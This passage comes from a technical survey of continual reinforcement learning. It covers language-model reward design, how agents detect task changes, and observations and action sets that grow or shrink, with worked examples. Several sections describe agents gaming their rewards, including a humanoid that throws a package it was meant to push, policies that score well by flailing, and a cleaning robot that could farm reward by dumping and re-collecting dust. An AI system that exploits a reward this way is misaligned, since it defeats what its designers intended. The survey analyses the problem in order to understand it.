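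Another option is to have a model watch the agent. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that was supposed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. When trained with rewards from *Eureka*'s loop, the humanoid threw the package to the target, which counts as success. The paper's own method, RDA, splits the instruction into steps and has a vision-language model score video of the agent on each one. With RDA, the humanoid pushed the package as instructed. However, the main evidence that RDA follows instructions better also comes from a vision-language model, so any blind spots the two models share would count in RDA's favour.

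In BIRD's tests, RDA was less consistent on tasks where a robot cares for a patient or a humanoid moves around, probably because video does not show contact forces and makes speed hard to judge. A vision-language judge was also least accurate on the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice as much as on the others. This makes it hard to choose between a good reward and a very good one. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model limited to yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures, and the researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

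A high score on a hand-written reference reward doesn't guarantee natural movement either. Two of BIRD's authors rated videos of trained policies, including 67 in which a humanoid had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In many of the videos, the humanoid moved forward by flailing.

The study was small, and both raters knew its purpose, though not which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54, from only 17 clips that both had rated). The researchers also picked clips to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 is not an estimate of how often this happens. But the main point doesn't depend on the raters' judgment, because two simple policies that the researchers wrote by hand, one that hops backwards and one that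 rocks in place, earned about as much reference reward as the nine. A better search would not fix this, since most of the methods choose between candidates using this same reward. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Forty policies for one reward

Each candidate reward function needs its own training run. *RF-Agent* (2026), which uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which earlier reward to build on, lists this as a main drawback of the approach. A standard BIRD search trains 40 policies, usually for a million steps each. On the humanoid tasks, a search took about 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A real robot taking 20 steps a second would need 23 days of nonstop practice to complete the same 40 million steps, so in effect the method requires a simulator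 of the new task.

A single search may not find a good reward function. Cardenoso and Caarls ran *Eureka*'s loop ten times for a four-legged robot that had to run fast, with 40 training runs each time. The best resulting reward gave an average speed of 7.82 with random seeds not used in the search, compared with 7.04 for the simulator's original reward. The average across the ten searches was only 5.55. They used a small language model, and stronger ones may be more reliable, but the rewards from most of the other models they tried were also worse than the original on average.

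Some methods use less training. CARD, one of the six methods in BIRD, used about a tenth of the training steps of the others. It did worse than they did, though by less than the difference in training would suggest. CARD first checks that a proposed reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones. This check requires successful attempts, which an agent may not have when a task is new.

The searches also hold the hyperparameters fixed, which can make them miss a good reward. Nolle and colleagues' symmetric parking reward did badly until they retuned the hyperparameters, so a search with the original ones would probably have rejected it. LIMEN, another of BIRD's 14 methods, widens the search to observations as well as rewards. Agents that learn from stored experience also have to recalculate the stored rewards, which come from the old function.

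### Noticing that the task has changed

Someone or something has to start the search for a new reward function. Guo and colleagues' agents received a signal at every change of task, and in *Eureka* and BIRD a person sets up each task. An agent working on its own would have to detect a change of task itself. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, covers change-point detection, which looks for shifts in the rewards or the dynamics. One technique assumes that observations are independent and normally distributed, which poorly describes what a moving robot sees from one moment to the next.

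Whether the detector catches a change also depends on what it monitors. When somebody puts a chair in front of the charger, the return of the cleaning robot with the ad hoc bonus falls from about 1 to 0.8, while its docking rate drops to zero. A detector that tracked the training reward might treat this as a minor dip. If the owner decides that the robot should keep out of the nursery, nothing in its rewards or observations changes until someone tells it.

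## Observations that leave out what a later task needs

A new reward function is of little use to an agent that cannot observe what the reward depends on. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot adds a penalty for entering the nursery, but the robot has only a bumper sensor. The sensor gives the same readings in the nursery as in the hall, so the penalty seems random and the robot can at most learn to drive less.

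Observations can also be good enough for each task on its own and still not show which task the agent is in. The number of inputs can change when an engineer adds a sensor or an old one breaks.

### Too little information and too much

The effect of removing an input depends on what the agent can still observe. *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) describes a simulated humanoid trained with some of its inputs removed. The paper's own method still learned well without both force data and mass and inertia data, because velocity showed how the body was moving. It learned much more slowly without both velocity data and mass and inertia data, since it had to work out the movement from positions and forces. Two comparison methods, tested with only one kind of input removed at a time, did worst without mass and inertia data. Their best rewards then averaged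 721 and 581, compared with 1,317 to 1,828 when velocity or forces were missing. The ranking of inputs by importance may therefore vary even within one task.

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) warns that too many observations make learning needlessly hard, which counts against including everything when the later tasks are unknown. The researchers trained an agent to explore as much as possible of a system's range of states. A full map of the regions already visited would grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so the agent gets a compressed version. The researchers chose the observations by comparing the training return of several candidate sets, so the choice depends on the task at hand, just as it does when designers tune rewards by trial and error.

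Inputs that a task doesn't need can also do harm later. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robot competition, discusses tasks that need only one of a robot's two arms. The other arm hardly moves in the training demonstrations, so if something nudges it afterwards, the policy receives inputs unlike any it trained on, and its errors can spread to the working arm. One team found in simulation that small disturbances to the unused arm could make the whole robot collapse, so it removed that arm's inputs and outputs. This solves the problem until a task needs both arms.

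### Searching for observations and rewards together

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) extend the use of language models from writing rewards to writing observations as well. In their system, LIMEN, a language model writes one short program that turns the simulator's full state into the agent's observation and another that computes the reward. LIMEN then follows much the same loop as *Eureka*. It trains three PPO agents with each pair of programs, and the feedback it gives the language model includes errors from failed programs. Each search tries 30 pairs, and an archive keeps pairs with different observation sizes and reward complexity so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

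The researchers tested LIMEN on three grid puzzles and two robot tasks:

- easy puzzle: pick up a blue pyramid
- medium puzzle: put a yellow pyramid next to a green square
- hard puzzle: pick up a pyramid in a four-room grid, which turns it into a ball, and put the ball next to a hexagon
- push recovery: keep a four-legged robot upright, and on average within 10 cm of its starting point, despite repeated pushes
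- arm tracking: follow a moving target with a robot arm, with an average error below 2 cm

In ten retraining runs with the best pair of observations and reward from each search, agents reached 99% success on the easy and medium puzzles, 85% on the hard one, 45% on arm tracking and 48% on push recovery. When LIMEN could change only the reward, success fell to 19% on the medium puzzle and 1% on the hard one. When it could change only the observations, arm tracking never succeeded. A designer who works only on rewards could therefore spend a long time on the puzzles without discovering that the observations are the obstacle.

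The joint search was not always best. On arm tracking, the reward-only search reached 70%, well above the joint search. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search made the observation too complex, since it fed 94 numbers into a policy network with only 32 units per layer. Nothing in the search discouraged large observations, and even the observation for the easy puzzle grew to 174 numbers.

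The standard observation in the puzzles is a 7 × 7 patch of a 9 × 9 or 13 × 13 grid. LIMEN's programs search the whole grid, so they can give the pyramid's position even when it lies outside that patch. They also compute distances, directions and the stage the agent has reached. The improvement therefore comes partly from new information and partly from better organisation, and the experiments do not separate the two. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would not have access to the simulator's full state.

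These helpful features also make the observation specific to the task. The program for the medium puzzle locates a yellow pyramid and a green square, and reports the nearest free cell beside the square. If the next task were to fetch a red ball, the agent would observe the ball only from within two cells, through a small local view that the program also includes. A new reward for fetching the ball would not fix this.

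The search is cheap, but it is unreliable on harder tasks. The five main searches took 11.4 hours in total on one graphics processor and cost $17.50 in language-model fees. The researchers ran the search for the hard puzzle five times. Two runs found good programs, and the 85% comes from one of these runs. The other three stayed below 10% success.

### Keeping the programs when the environment changes

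Jaswal and colleagues also tested whether the observation and reward programs for each robot task would still work if the environment changed. They kept the programs the same and trained new agents in the altered environment.

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes twice as strong | 50.3% | 17.8% |
| Pushes more frequent | 50.3% | 10.3% |
| Target moves faster | 53.9% | 45.1% |
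| Target follows a wider path | 53.9% | 29.9% |

The starting figures differ from the earlier 48% and 45% because they average five training runs instead of ten.

The researchers take it as a good sign that success never fell to zero. The old programs may not explain all of the loss, because the changed tasks may simply be harder. A robot that gets pushed twice as hard may fall over whatever it observes. Running a new search in each changed environment would show how much of the loss comes from the old programs, but Jaswal and colleagues did not do this. If the new programs also succeeded only about 18% of the time with the stronger pushes, the old programs would not explain the loss, whereas a 50% success rate would mean that keeping them accounted for most of it.

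The arm-tracking program predicts where the target will be at six later moments, using the frequencies and phases of the target's path, which it reads from the simulator. The simulator does not supply the path's width, so the program probably contains it as a fixed number, although the instructions to the language model explicitly forbade such numbers. Its predictions would then stay correct when the target speeds up but go wrong when the path widens. This is a plausible explanation for the larger drop, but the wider path also makes the arm reach further, which could contribute.

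### Opposite rewards in the same state

Suppose an agent chooses left or right once, and then the episode ends. Task A gives a reward of +1 for left and −1 for right, and task B reverses these rewards. The agent observes the same thing in both tasks. Because the episode ends after one action, each action's Q-value is its expected reward.

| Training | Q-value of left | Q-value of right |
|---|---|---|
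| Task A only | 1 | −1 |
| Task A, then task B for a long time | −1 | 1 |
| Equal mix of both | 0 | 0 |
| 70% task A, 30% task B | 0.4 | −0.4 |

With an equal mix, the Q-value of left is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The agent has no reason to prefer either action and earns 0 on average, although an agent that knew the task could earn 1 every time. With the 70/30 mix, the agent always goes left, which is wrong on task B.

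In sequential training, the Q-values follow the current task with a delay. A standard update moves the value part of the way towards the latest reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Suppose an agent has been fully trained on task A and has a learning rate α of 0.1. After it tries left n times in task B, the Q-value of left is −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ. If it tries right just as often, right, the better action in task B, has the higher Q-value after seven tries of each. When task A returns, the agent needs seven more tries of each. An agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value would never recover in this example. It would never try right, which still has a value of −1 from task A, because the value of left would fall towards −1 without reaching it.

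Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, called this problem interference and distinguished it from forgetting. They trained an SAC agent to hold a pendulum at +90° in one task and −90° in the other, using a replay buffer that mixed experience from both. The agent learned to hold it at 0°, which was wrong for both tasks. Replay normally reduces forgetting, but here it preserved contradictory rewards for the same situation.

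Changing the size of the replay buffer only changes which task suffers. In *Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, Denker and Gepperth trained a simulated robot with a camera to drive up to coloured cubes. In the first task, the red cube was too heavy to move, and the robot was supposed to approach it without touching it. In the third task, an identical-looking red cube was light, and the robot was supposed to push it. The table gives the average rewards after training on the third task with a standard replay buffer. The best possible rewards were about 8 for leaving the cube alone and 18 for pushing it.

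| Steps the buffer can hold | Leave the red cube alone | Push the red cube |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.35 | 17.11 |
| 5,000 | −1.20 | 17.33 |
| 15,000 | 2.99 | 12.91 |
| 50,000 | 8.93 | 8.70 |

The agents with small buffers learned to push but lost the older behaviour, while those with large buffers kept some of it but pushed less well. The difference between the last two rows is probably due to chance, since each setting had only three runs. Each task lasted 5,000 steps, so both buffers held the same 15,000 steps of experience at that point.

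Whether the small buffers did badly depends on whether heavy red cubes come back. If they don't, the agent should forget the old behaviour, and a large buffer only slows it down. If they do, the agent needs both behaviours and some way to tell which one applies.

### Separate outputs, split values and a shared world model

Kessler and colleagues gave each task its own output layer, or head, on top of layers shared by all tasks. Their method, OWL, empties the replay buffer whenever the task changes and uses elastic weight consolidation to protect the shared layers. Someone has to signal each change during training.

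At test time, OWL chooses a head by comparing the rewards the agent receives with the rewards each head's Q-values imply, and it increasingly picks the heads that predict well. In the left/right example, the head for task A predicts +1 for going left. If the agent goes left and gets −1, OWL becomes more likely to use the other head.

The researchers tested OWL on five small mazes that can look identical at the start. An agent with one head and a shared replay buffer scored 0.01, where 1 is about the best possible. OWL scored 0.59 when it had to identify the maze on its own and 0.85 when it was told which maze it was in. An agent with a separate head and replay buffer for every maze scored 0.99. Separate heads resolve the conflict between mazes that look alike, but the shared layers still forget, which explains the gap between 0.85 and 0.99. OWL also identifies tasks by prediction error, so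 it may too often pick a head trained on a task with rare rewards, because that head has small errors almost everywhere.

Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, keep one set of Q-values but split each into two parts:

Q(s, a) = Q_P(s, a) + Q_T(s, a)

The permanent part Q_P changes slowly, and the transient part Q_T quickly learns whatever correction the current task needs. When the task changes, the agent updates the permanent part and resets the transient part to 0. When the agent is predicting the value of a fixed policy, the permanent part provably converges to the average value over all tasks.

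In the left/right example, that average is 0 for both actions, which is useless as a policy but a good starting point for learning. After the reset, trying left once in task B lowers its value to −0.1, so the agent prefers right. The agent with ordinary Q-values needed seven tries of each action. But the agent with split values never stores the solution to either task, so it has to relearn which action is better after every change.

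A second version doesn't need a signal when the task changes. It updates the permanent part at regular intervals and shrinks the transient part by a fixed factor each time. Anand and Precup tested it in a large grid world where the rewards for coloured items flipped every 150,000 steps. It earned more reward than DQN, and more than DQN with a large replay buffer, whose old samples had become misleading. It also beat a network that had a separate head for each task and received the current task as input. While a head was unused, the shared layers below it kept changing, so the head no longer matched them when its task returned. Kessler and colleagues had used elastic weight consolidation to limit this effect. Anand and Precup note that separate heads might do better in larger networks, or if the shared layers were trained first and then frozen.

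Another option is to learn only what the tasks have in common. In the left/right example, each action leads to the same place in both tasks, so a single model of the dynamics can be correct for both. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) train one such model for all tasks. The agent plans with this model and the current reward function, which the researchers supply whenever the task changes.

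Their model turns the current state and action into a long list of fixed features φ and predicts the change of state as a weighted sum of them. The best weights have an exact formula:

W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹B

Here A and B are sums over all past steps: A adds up the products of the features with each other, and B adds up the products of the features with the observed changes. I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strongly the formula favours small weights. New experience adds to these sums and cannot overwrite earlier experience. To save time, the agent recomputes only the weights that the latest step involves.

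After six robot-arm tasks in a row, the agent succeeded on 72.9% of attempts, averaged over all six. A neural network that kept all past data and retrained on it reached 73.1%, and one trained only on the latest data reached 24.9%.

This approach still depends on well-chosen observations. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark used the same slot of the observation for the positions of a door handle and a drawer handle. A door handle moves in an arc and a drawer handle in a straight line, so the same observation and pull can lead to different results. A single model would have to learn two incompatible sets of dynamics, much as the single Q-value had to fit two incompatible rewards. Liu and colleagues avoided the conflict by building all six tasks into one scene.

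### Detecting a new task from observations

An agent that isn't told when its task changes can try to detect the change from its observations. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition*, Erden, Gasmi and Faltings (2025) train a separate policy and autoencoder for each task. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and it reconstructs accurately only inputs similar to those it was trained on. At the start of each episode, the agent passes its observations through every autoencoder. If at least one autoencoder's reconstruction error is below its threshold, the agent uses the policy paired with the autoencoder with the smallest error. Otherwise, it treats the task as new and trains another policy and autoencoder.

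The method worked well on three Atari games and on three grid tasks, one with lava, one with a locked door and one with moving obstacles. In every run the agent created three policies. After the third game, its average score over all three was 0.945 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.310 for a single policy network trained on each game in turn.

The method relies on these tasks looking different, so it cannot detect a change in the reward alone. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that the observations of an agent acting at random cannot reveal such a change. Those observations depend on where the agent starts and on the dynamics, and the reward affects neither. Once the agent acts on what it has learned, its observations depend on the reward, but they also shift whenever its behaviour improves. A detector could then mistake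 progress on the old task for the start of a new one.

Erden and colleagues suggest adding the rewards to the autoencoder's inputs. In the left/right example, rewards alone would not be enough if the agent acted at random, because it would get +1 half the time and −1 half the time in both tasks. The detector would also need to know which action earned each reward. The change of task would be easier to detect if the agent followed its policy for task A, since its rewards would change from +1 to −1. But the agent would still have to act before the change could be detected, and Erden and colleagues' agent chooses its policy at the start of the episode.

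### Adding and removing inputs

After adding a sensor, an engineer cannot simply load the old weights, because the input layer has grown. Even *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026), which lets rewards and actions change, keeps the set of states fixed and leaves changes in that set to earlier work.

A simple solution is to keep the old weights and give the new inputs weights of zero. If W holds the first layer's weights, x the old inputs and x_new the new ones, the wider layer computes

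[W 0] [x; x_new] = Wx

so the network's output is the same as before, whatever the new sensor reads. Training can then find out whether the sensor is useful.

Bonnici, Gouaïch and Michel (2020), in *Input Addition and Deletion in Reinforcement*, tested this idea with a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past inputs. The network had to compute a target sequence from one or two input sequences. They trained it with one input, added the second with zero weights, and trained it further. For comparison, they trained a new network with both inputs from the start. They varied how predictable the inputs were, how similar they were, which of them mattered and how complex the target was, and ran every combination 1,000 times.

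On average, the widened network had lower errors than the new one. It did better even when the first input was irrelevant to the target and unrelated to the second. Bonnici and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned something general about the data, or just learned to ignore the useless input.

They also removed an input and kept the remaining weights. When the task needed the lost input and the remaining one could not replace it, both the old network and a new one failed. When the two inputs were copies, the old network recovered and did better than a new one, but its errors usually rose at first. Removing an input takes away its contribution to the next layer, so it can change the output immediately, unlike adding an input with zero weights.

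Despite the paper's title, this experiment used supervised learning. The network received the correct output for every example, and its outputs had no effect on its later inputs. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn how a new sensor is useful through its own actions. If its old policy never leads it into situations where the sensor matters, the weights that start at zero may stay close to zero.

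*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) used the method in reinforcement learning, widening the policy of a simulated humanoid from 253 to 274 inputs. The new policy's actions matched the old policy's to within 0.00001. The critic, the network that estimates values during training, was widened in the same way, so its estimates did not jump either.

Zero weights can still learn, because the gradient for the new weights is

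∂L/∂W_new = δ x_newᵀ

where L is the training loss and δ is the error signal that reaches the first layer. That signal comes back through later layers that are already trained, so it is generally not zero. If a sensor reads 2 and the error signal is 0.3, the gradient is 0.6 and the weight starts to move at once. The optimiser does lose its running averages of past gradients, because they have the old shape, and training may be unsteady for a while.

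This works when the old inputs keep their meaning. If a new camera replaces the old one, all the inputs change together and the old weights no longer apply. *Reward as Observation* (2026) avoids this problem with a policy whose only inputs are its past rewards and actions. In a car-racing game, the car keeps going while the reward stays high and corrects its steering when the reward drops. The researchers trained this policy in a game seen from above, with guidance from an ordinary image-based policy, and it could then drive in a 3D version without further training. It also taught a new image-based policy, which learned much faster than one trained from scratch. The dynamics were the same in both versions, and the policy needs frequent rewards, because a reward only at the finish line would give it nothing to react to during the race.

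## Action sets that grow, shrink or change

An engineer who adds a sensor can give the new inputs weights of zero and leave the agent's behaviour as it was. A new action has no equally neutral starting point. A policy network usually has one output zᵢ for each action and turns the outputs into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A network with three outputs cannot choose a fourth action. The engineer can add a fourth output with weights of zero, so that z₄ = 0, but the new action's probability then depends on the other three outputs. If they are 4, 0 and 0 in some state, the new action gets a probability of 2%. If they are −1, −5 and −5, it gets 72%, even though the old policy is the same in both cases, because only the differences between outputs matter.

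### When an action disappears

If an action becomes unavailable, the simplest fix is to set its probability to zero and scale up the rest so they sum to 1. For example, if a policy gives 0.6 to the missing action and 0.1 and 0.3 to the other two, those two become 0.25 and 0.75. PPO learns by comparing the policy's new probabilities with those it had when it gathered the experience. If the stored probability is still 0.1 for an action that the agent took 25% of the time, the updates will be wrong.

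*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learning sometimes failed completely when a wrapper around PPO removed unavailable actions. The best remedy was to let the agent choose any action and have the simulator replace unavailable choices with random available ones, without telling the agent. This substitution is harmless in a simulator but could be risky on a real robot.

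Methods that learn Q-values have a different problem, because they estimate an action's value from the best action in the next state, which may no longer be available. Suppose that action had a value of 10 and the best remaining one has a value of 4. With γ = 0.9, the step into that state is now worth 3.6, but its estimate stays at 9 unless the engineer excludes the missing action from the calculation. Even then, the correction has to propagate back through all the states that lead there.

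### A new row in the Q-table

De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo designed MORPHIN, which they present in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, for agents whose goals change and whose action sets grow. It stores Q-values in a table with a row for each action and a column for each state. After each step it corrects one entry:

E = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

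Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α*E

Here E is the prediction error, the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′, and α* is the learning rate. When a new action arrives, MORPHIN adds a row of zeros and keeps the rest of the table. It then changes how much the agent explores and how fast it learns.

The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. The exploration rate is

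ε = ε_min + (1 − ε_min) exp(−dn)

where n is the number of episodes since the last detected change and d sets the speed of decay. A change resets n to 0, which makes the agent act entirely at random at first. The learning rate depends on the prediction error:

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + exp(−(|E| − k)))

If α = 0.1, α_max = 0.8 and k = 5, the learning rate is about 0.10 when the error is 0, 0.45 when it is 5 and 0.80 when it is 10.

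Without this help, an agent may never try a new action whose values start at zero. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, nothing else earns a reward, and γ = 0.9. On a square four moves from the goal, the best old action has a value of 0.9³ × 100 ≈ 73. A new "jump" action covers two squares at once, so jumping once and then walking is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81, but the entry for "jump" starts at 0. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action therefore never jumps.

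An agent that only occasionally acts at random is slow to learn the jump's value. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, it must jump from this square 22 times before the jump's value overtakes the old action's. If it acts at random 5% of the time and has five actions, those 22 jumps take about 2,200 visits to the square. MORPHIN makes the agent jump more often and learn more from each jump. The first error is 81, which raises the learning rate to its maximum of 0.8, so two jumps are enough.

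Now suppose that reaching the goal adds no reward and every step gives a reward of −1. The best old action has a value of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ −3.4, so the new action, which again starts at 0, looks better and the agent tries it first. This helps if jumping works. But if a wall blocks the jump and the agent stays where it is, it will jump at the wall 42 times before it returns to its old route, given a learning rate of 0.1.

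Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential, so it also changes how a new action's starting value of 0 compares with the values of old actions. If the first square's potential were 73, the old action's value would also be 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer it to the jump.

### Detecting a change from the rewards

MORPHIN detects changes with the Page-Hinkley test, which it applies to the total reward of each episode. Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues (2007) describe the test in *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, which concerns a website choosing news stories for its visitors. The test keeps a running sum,

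m_T = Σₜ (rₜ − r̄ₜ + δ)

where r̄ₜ is the average reward up to time t and δ is a small tolerance. It signals a change when m_T has dropped by more than a threshold H below its highest value so far.

While rewards are steady, each episode adds δ to the sum, which stays at its maximum. If the reward falls to 20 after 300 episodes at 80, each further episode lowers the sum by almost 60. With δ = 0.5 and H = 300, two of the settings given for MORPHIN, the alarm comes after six low-reward episodes.

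If the same rewards were 100 times smaller, the sum would never drop by more than 3, and the alarm would never go off. Hartland and colleagues, whose rewards were clicks, got their best results with δ = 0.005 and a threshold of 80. The constant k in the learning rate has the same weakness, since errors that never exceed 1 would hardly change the rate when k = 5. MORPHIN's designers chose these settings by experiment to suit the reward scale of each environment, but nobody can do that for unforeseen tasks.

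MORPHIN's change-detection test missed one change in a simulation of traffic lights at a two-lane junction. The actions were signal phases that let different numbers of cars through, and the reward penalised long queues and green time for empty lanes. When traffic increased at episode 3,000, the test detected the change, the agent received more aggressive phases, and its performance recovered quickly. The test did not detect the decrease in traffic at episode 8,000. The researchers attribute this to the new rewards falling within the range already seen and not exceeding the test's threshold.

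The direction of the change in reward may also matter. In the form that Hartland and colleagues describe, the test adds up only falls in reward, so it could not have signalled an improvement of any size. The MORPHIN paper does not state which form it used. Both agents did better in the lighter traffic, but their policies may still have been poorly suited to it, because signal phases that suit heavy traffic may waste green time on empty lanes.

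Adding an action doesn't lower the reward either. Hartland and colleagues explicitly set aside the case in which the current best option stays as good as before but another becomes better, and a useful new action creates this case. MORPHIN treats the addition of an action as a change in itself. In practice, the program that adds the row would have to trigger the exploration, because the rewards don't change when the action is added.

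False alarms are harmful too, since each one sends MORPHIN's agent back to random behaviour. Hartland and colleagues responded to alarms less drastically. They ran the old learner alongside a new one, let a third algorithm choose between them for 1,000 steps, and kept whichever had done better.

### Results in the grid world

De la Rosa and colleagues compared MORPHIN with ordinary Q-learning on a 9 × 9 grid, where the goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

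| | MORPHIN | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to recover from first change | 136 | 256 |
| Second change | 175 | Did not recover |
| Third change | 168 | Did not recover |
| Total steps in 1,500 episodes | 23,292 | 40,684 |

Q-learning had a fixed learning rate, and its exploration declined over the run and was never renewed, so it was bound to adapt poorly to later changes. An agent that explored at a constant rate would have been a stronger baseline. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of renewed exploration from that of the adjustable learning rate.

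The recovery times don't support the researchers' conclusion that MORPHIN retains what it has learned. They base that conclusion on its table, which still holds high values for both goals at the end. But the agent took longer to recover from the second and third changes than from the first, even though both returned the goal to corners it already knew. The observations contain only the agent's position, so the table can't store separate values for each goal, and high values left over from the other corner may lead the agent the wrong way.

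In another test, a jump action became available at episode 300 of 400. MORPHIN used it to find a shorter route, while Q-learning kept its old route, as expected from the comparison of 73 with 0. The researchers show this result as maps of the Q-values, without numerical results. They leave neural networks and the removal of actions to later work.

A table also has a separate entry for the jump in every square, so what an agent learns about jumping from one square doesn't carry over to the next.

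### Describing actions by their effects

An agent can learn about a new action faster if it recognises that the action resembles an old one. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*. Their algorithm, LAICA, splits the policy into two parts. The first uses the state to select a point e in a space of possible effects, and the second converts e into one of the available actions. Only the second part has to grow when new actions arrive.

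LAICA learns the effects of actions from records of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. One network estimates e from s and s′, the converter turns e into an action, and training brings that action closer to the recorded action a. This needs no rewards, so it usually takes much less experience than learning the policy. If a jump to the right has nearly the same effect as a step to the right, their values of e end up close together, and a policy that already tends to go right can use the jump.

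The method assumes that similar actions have similar effects. Formally, the next-state probabilities of two actions may differ by at most ρ times the distance between the actions. Chandak and colleagues prove that the best policy for the current actions then falls short of the best policy for all possible actions by at most

γρεR_max / (1 − γ)²

where ε measures the gaps between neighbouring available actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The loss therefore shrinks as new actions fill the gaps. The bound is loose, though. With γ = 0.9 and ρε = 0.1, it allows a loss of 9R_max, when no policy can earn more than 10R_max.

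The researchers tested LAICA on a maze with 256 possible movements and on two recommendation tasks, one with 1,498 video tutorials and one with 1,843 software tools. The agent started with a fifth of the actions and received another fifth at each change. The better of two versions of LAICA did almost twice as well as either of two other agents, one that started afresh after each change and one that added new outputs to its old policy. The second agent kept its old behaviour but made poor use of the new actions. LAICA was already ahead before the first change, so only part of its advantage comes from adapting to new actions. The recommendation tasks used simulated users based on real click records, not live users.

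Chandak and colleagues don't expect the method to work if new actions are unrelated to old ones. They suggest the method could replace a removed action with the most similar remaining action, but they did not test this.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did test removal, in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*. Their method, AACL, also learns actions from state changes without rewards. Whenever the action set changes, the agent first acts at random for 10,000 steps. An encoder f turns each pair of states into a representation, and a decoder g predicts the action from it, with the loss

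L = −Σ log g(a | f(s, s′))

New actions get new output neurons, and a mask switches off the outputs for removed actions. Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to the decoder. The agent then trains its policy as usual to choose representations.

The researchers used three games: MiniGrid, in which the agent crosses an empty room; Bigfish, in which a fish eats smaller fish; and Atlantis, in which the agent defends a city with cannons. Each game had three tasks that differed only in the available actions. The table gives the average score across all three tasks at the end of training. Fine-tuning means training one ordinary agent on each task in turn.

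| Game and change | Fine-tuning | AACL | All actions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, 3 to 7 actions | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, 7 to 3 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Bigfish, 3 to 9 | 15.13 | 18.27 | 24.77 |
| Bigfish, 9 to 3 | 3.01 | 10.03 | 24.77 |
| Atlantis, 2 to 4 | 51,312 | 59,498 | 296,949 |
| Atlantis, 4 to 2 | 2,913 | 32,818 | 296,949 |

AACL helped most when the action set shrank, but on Atlantis it still scored only 11% as much as an agent that had every action throughout. On the shrinking MiniGrid sequence, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 when the agent explored with its previous policy instead of at random.

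Fine-tuning did poorly on shrinking action sets. In MiniGrid, training with three actions lowered the agent's scores on the earlier five-action and seven-action tasks by 0.56 and 0.60, even though the same three actions are available in those tasks and the agent could have kept using them without losing anything. The outputs for the missing actions probably no longer matched the shared layers when those actions returned, as Anand and Precup found with unused heads.

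These tests favour changes for which a substitute exists. Pan, Liu and colleagues left out games in which losing an action could make the task impossible, and chose actions with similar properties. They also assume that the optimal policy gives each shared action the same probability before and after a change. Their own example contradicts this, because a cleaning robot that can no longer move forward must use its other movements where it used to drive forward. The algorithm can still run when the assumption is false.

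A more important limitation for rewards is that both methods compare actions by how they change the state, so two movements that lead to the same place look alike even if one uses far more power. Chandak and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming the reward depends only on the state. AACL allows rewards for actions, but assumes an action earns the same reward in every task.

### A new action under an old reward

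An unchanged reward function can become wrong when the agent gains a new action. Suppose a cleaning robot picks up one unit of dust per step, earning 1 for each, and the floor has five units. Then an upgrade lets it empty its bin, which drops all five units back on the floor in one step. The owner would want to subtract 5 for this, but the reward function has no such penalty because the robot couldn't empty its bin before the upgrade. The table gives returns for γ = 0.9.

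| Behaviour | Written reward | Reward the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up two units and stop | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Clean the whole floor once | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Clean, empty the bin on the floor, repeat | 8.74 | 2.44 |

Cleaning the floor once was optimal under both rewards until the agent gained the new action. Now the agent can earn more of the written reward by spreading the dust and collecting it again forever. MORPHIN's renewed exploration makes the agent try the new action in many different situations, so it would probably find this loophole quickly.

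*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines two reward functions as hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return under one reward and lower it under the other. While the robot has only its old actions, every policy earns the same return under both rewards, so they are not hackable and no test could tell them apart. After the upgrade, switching from the second behaviour in the table to the third raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

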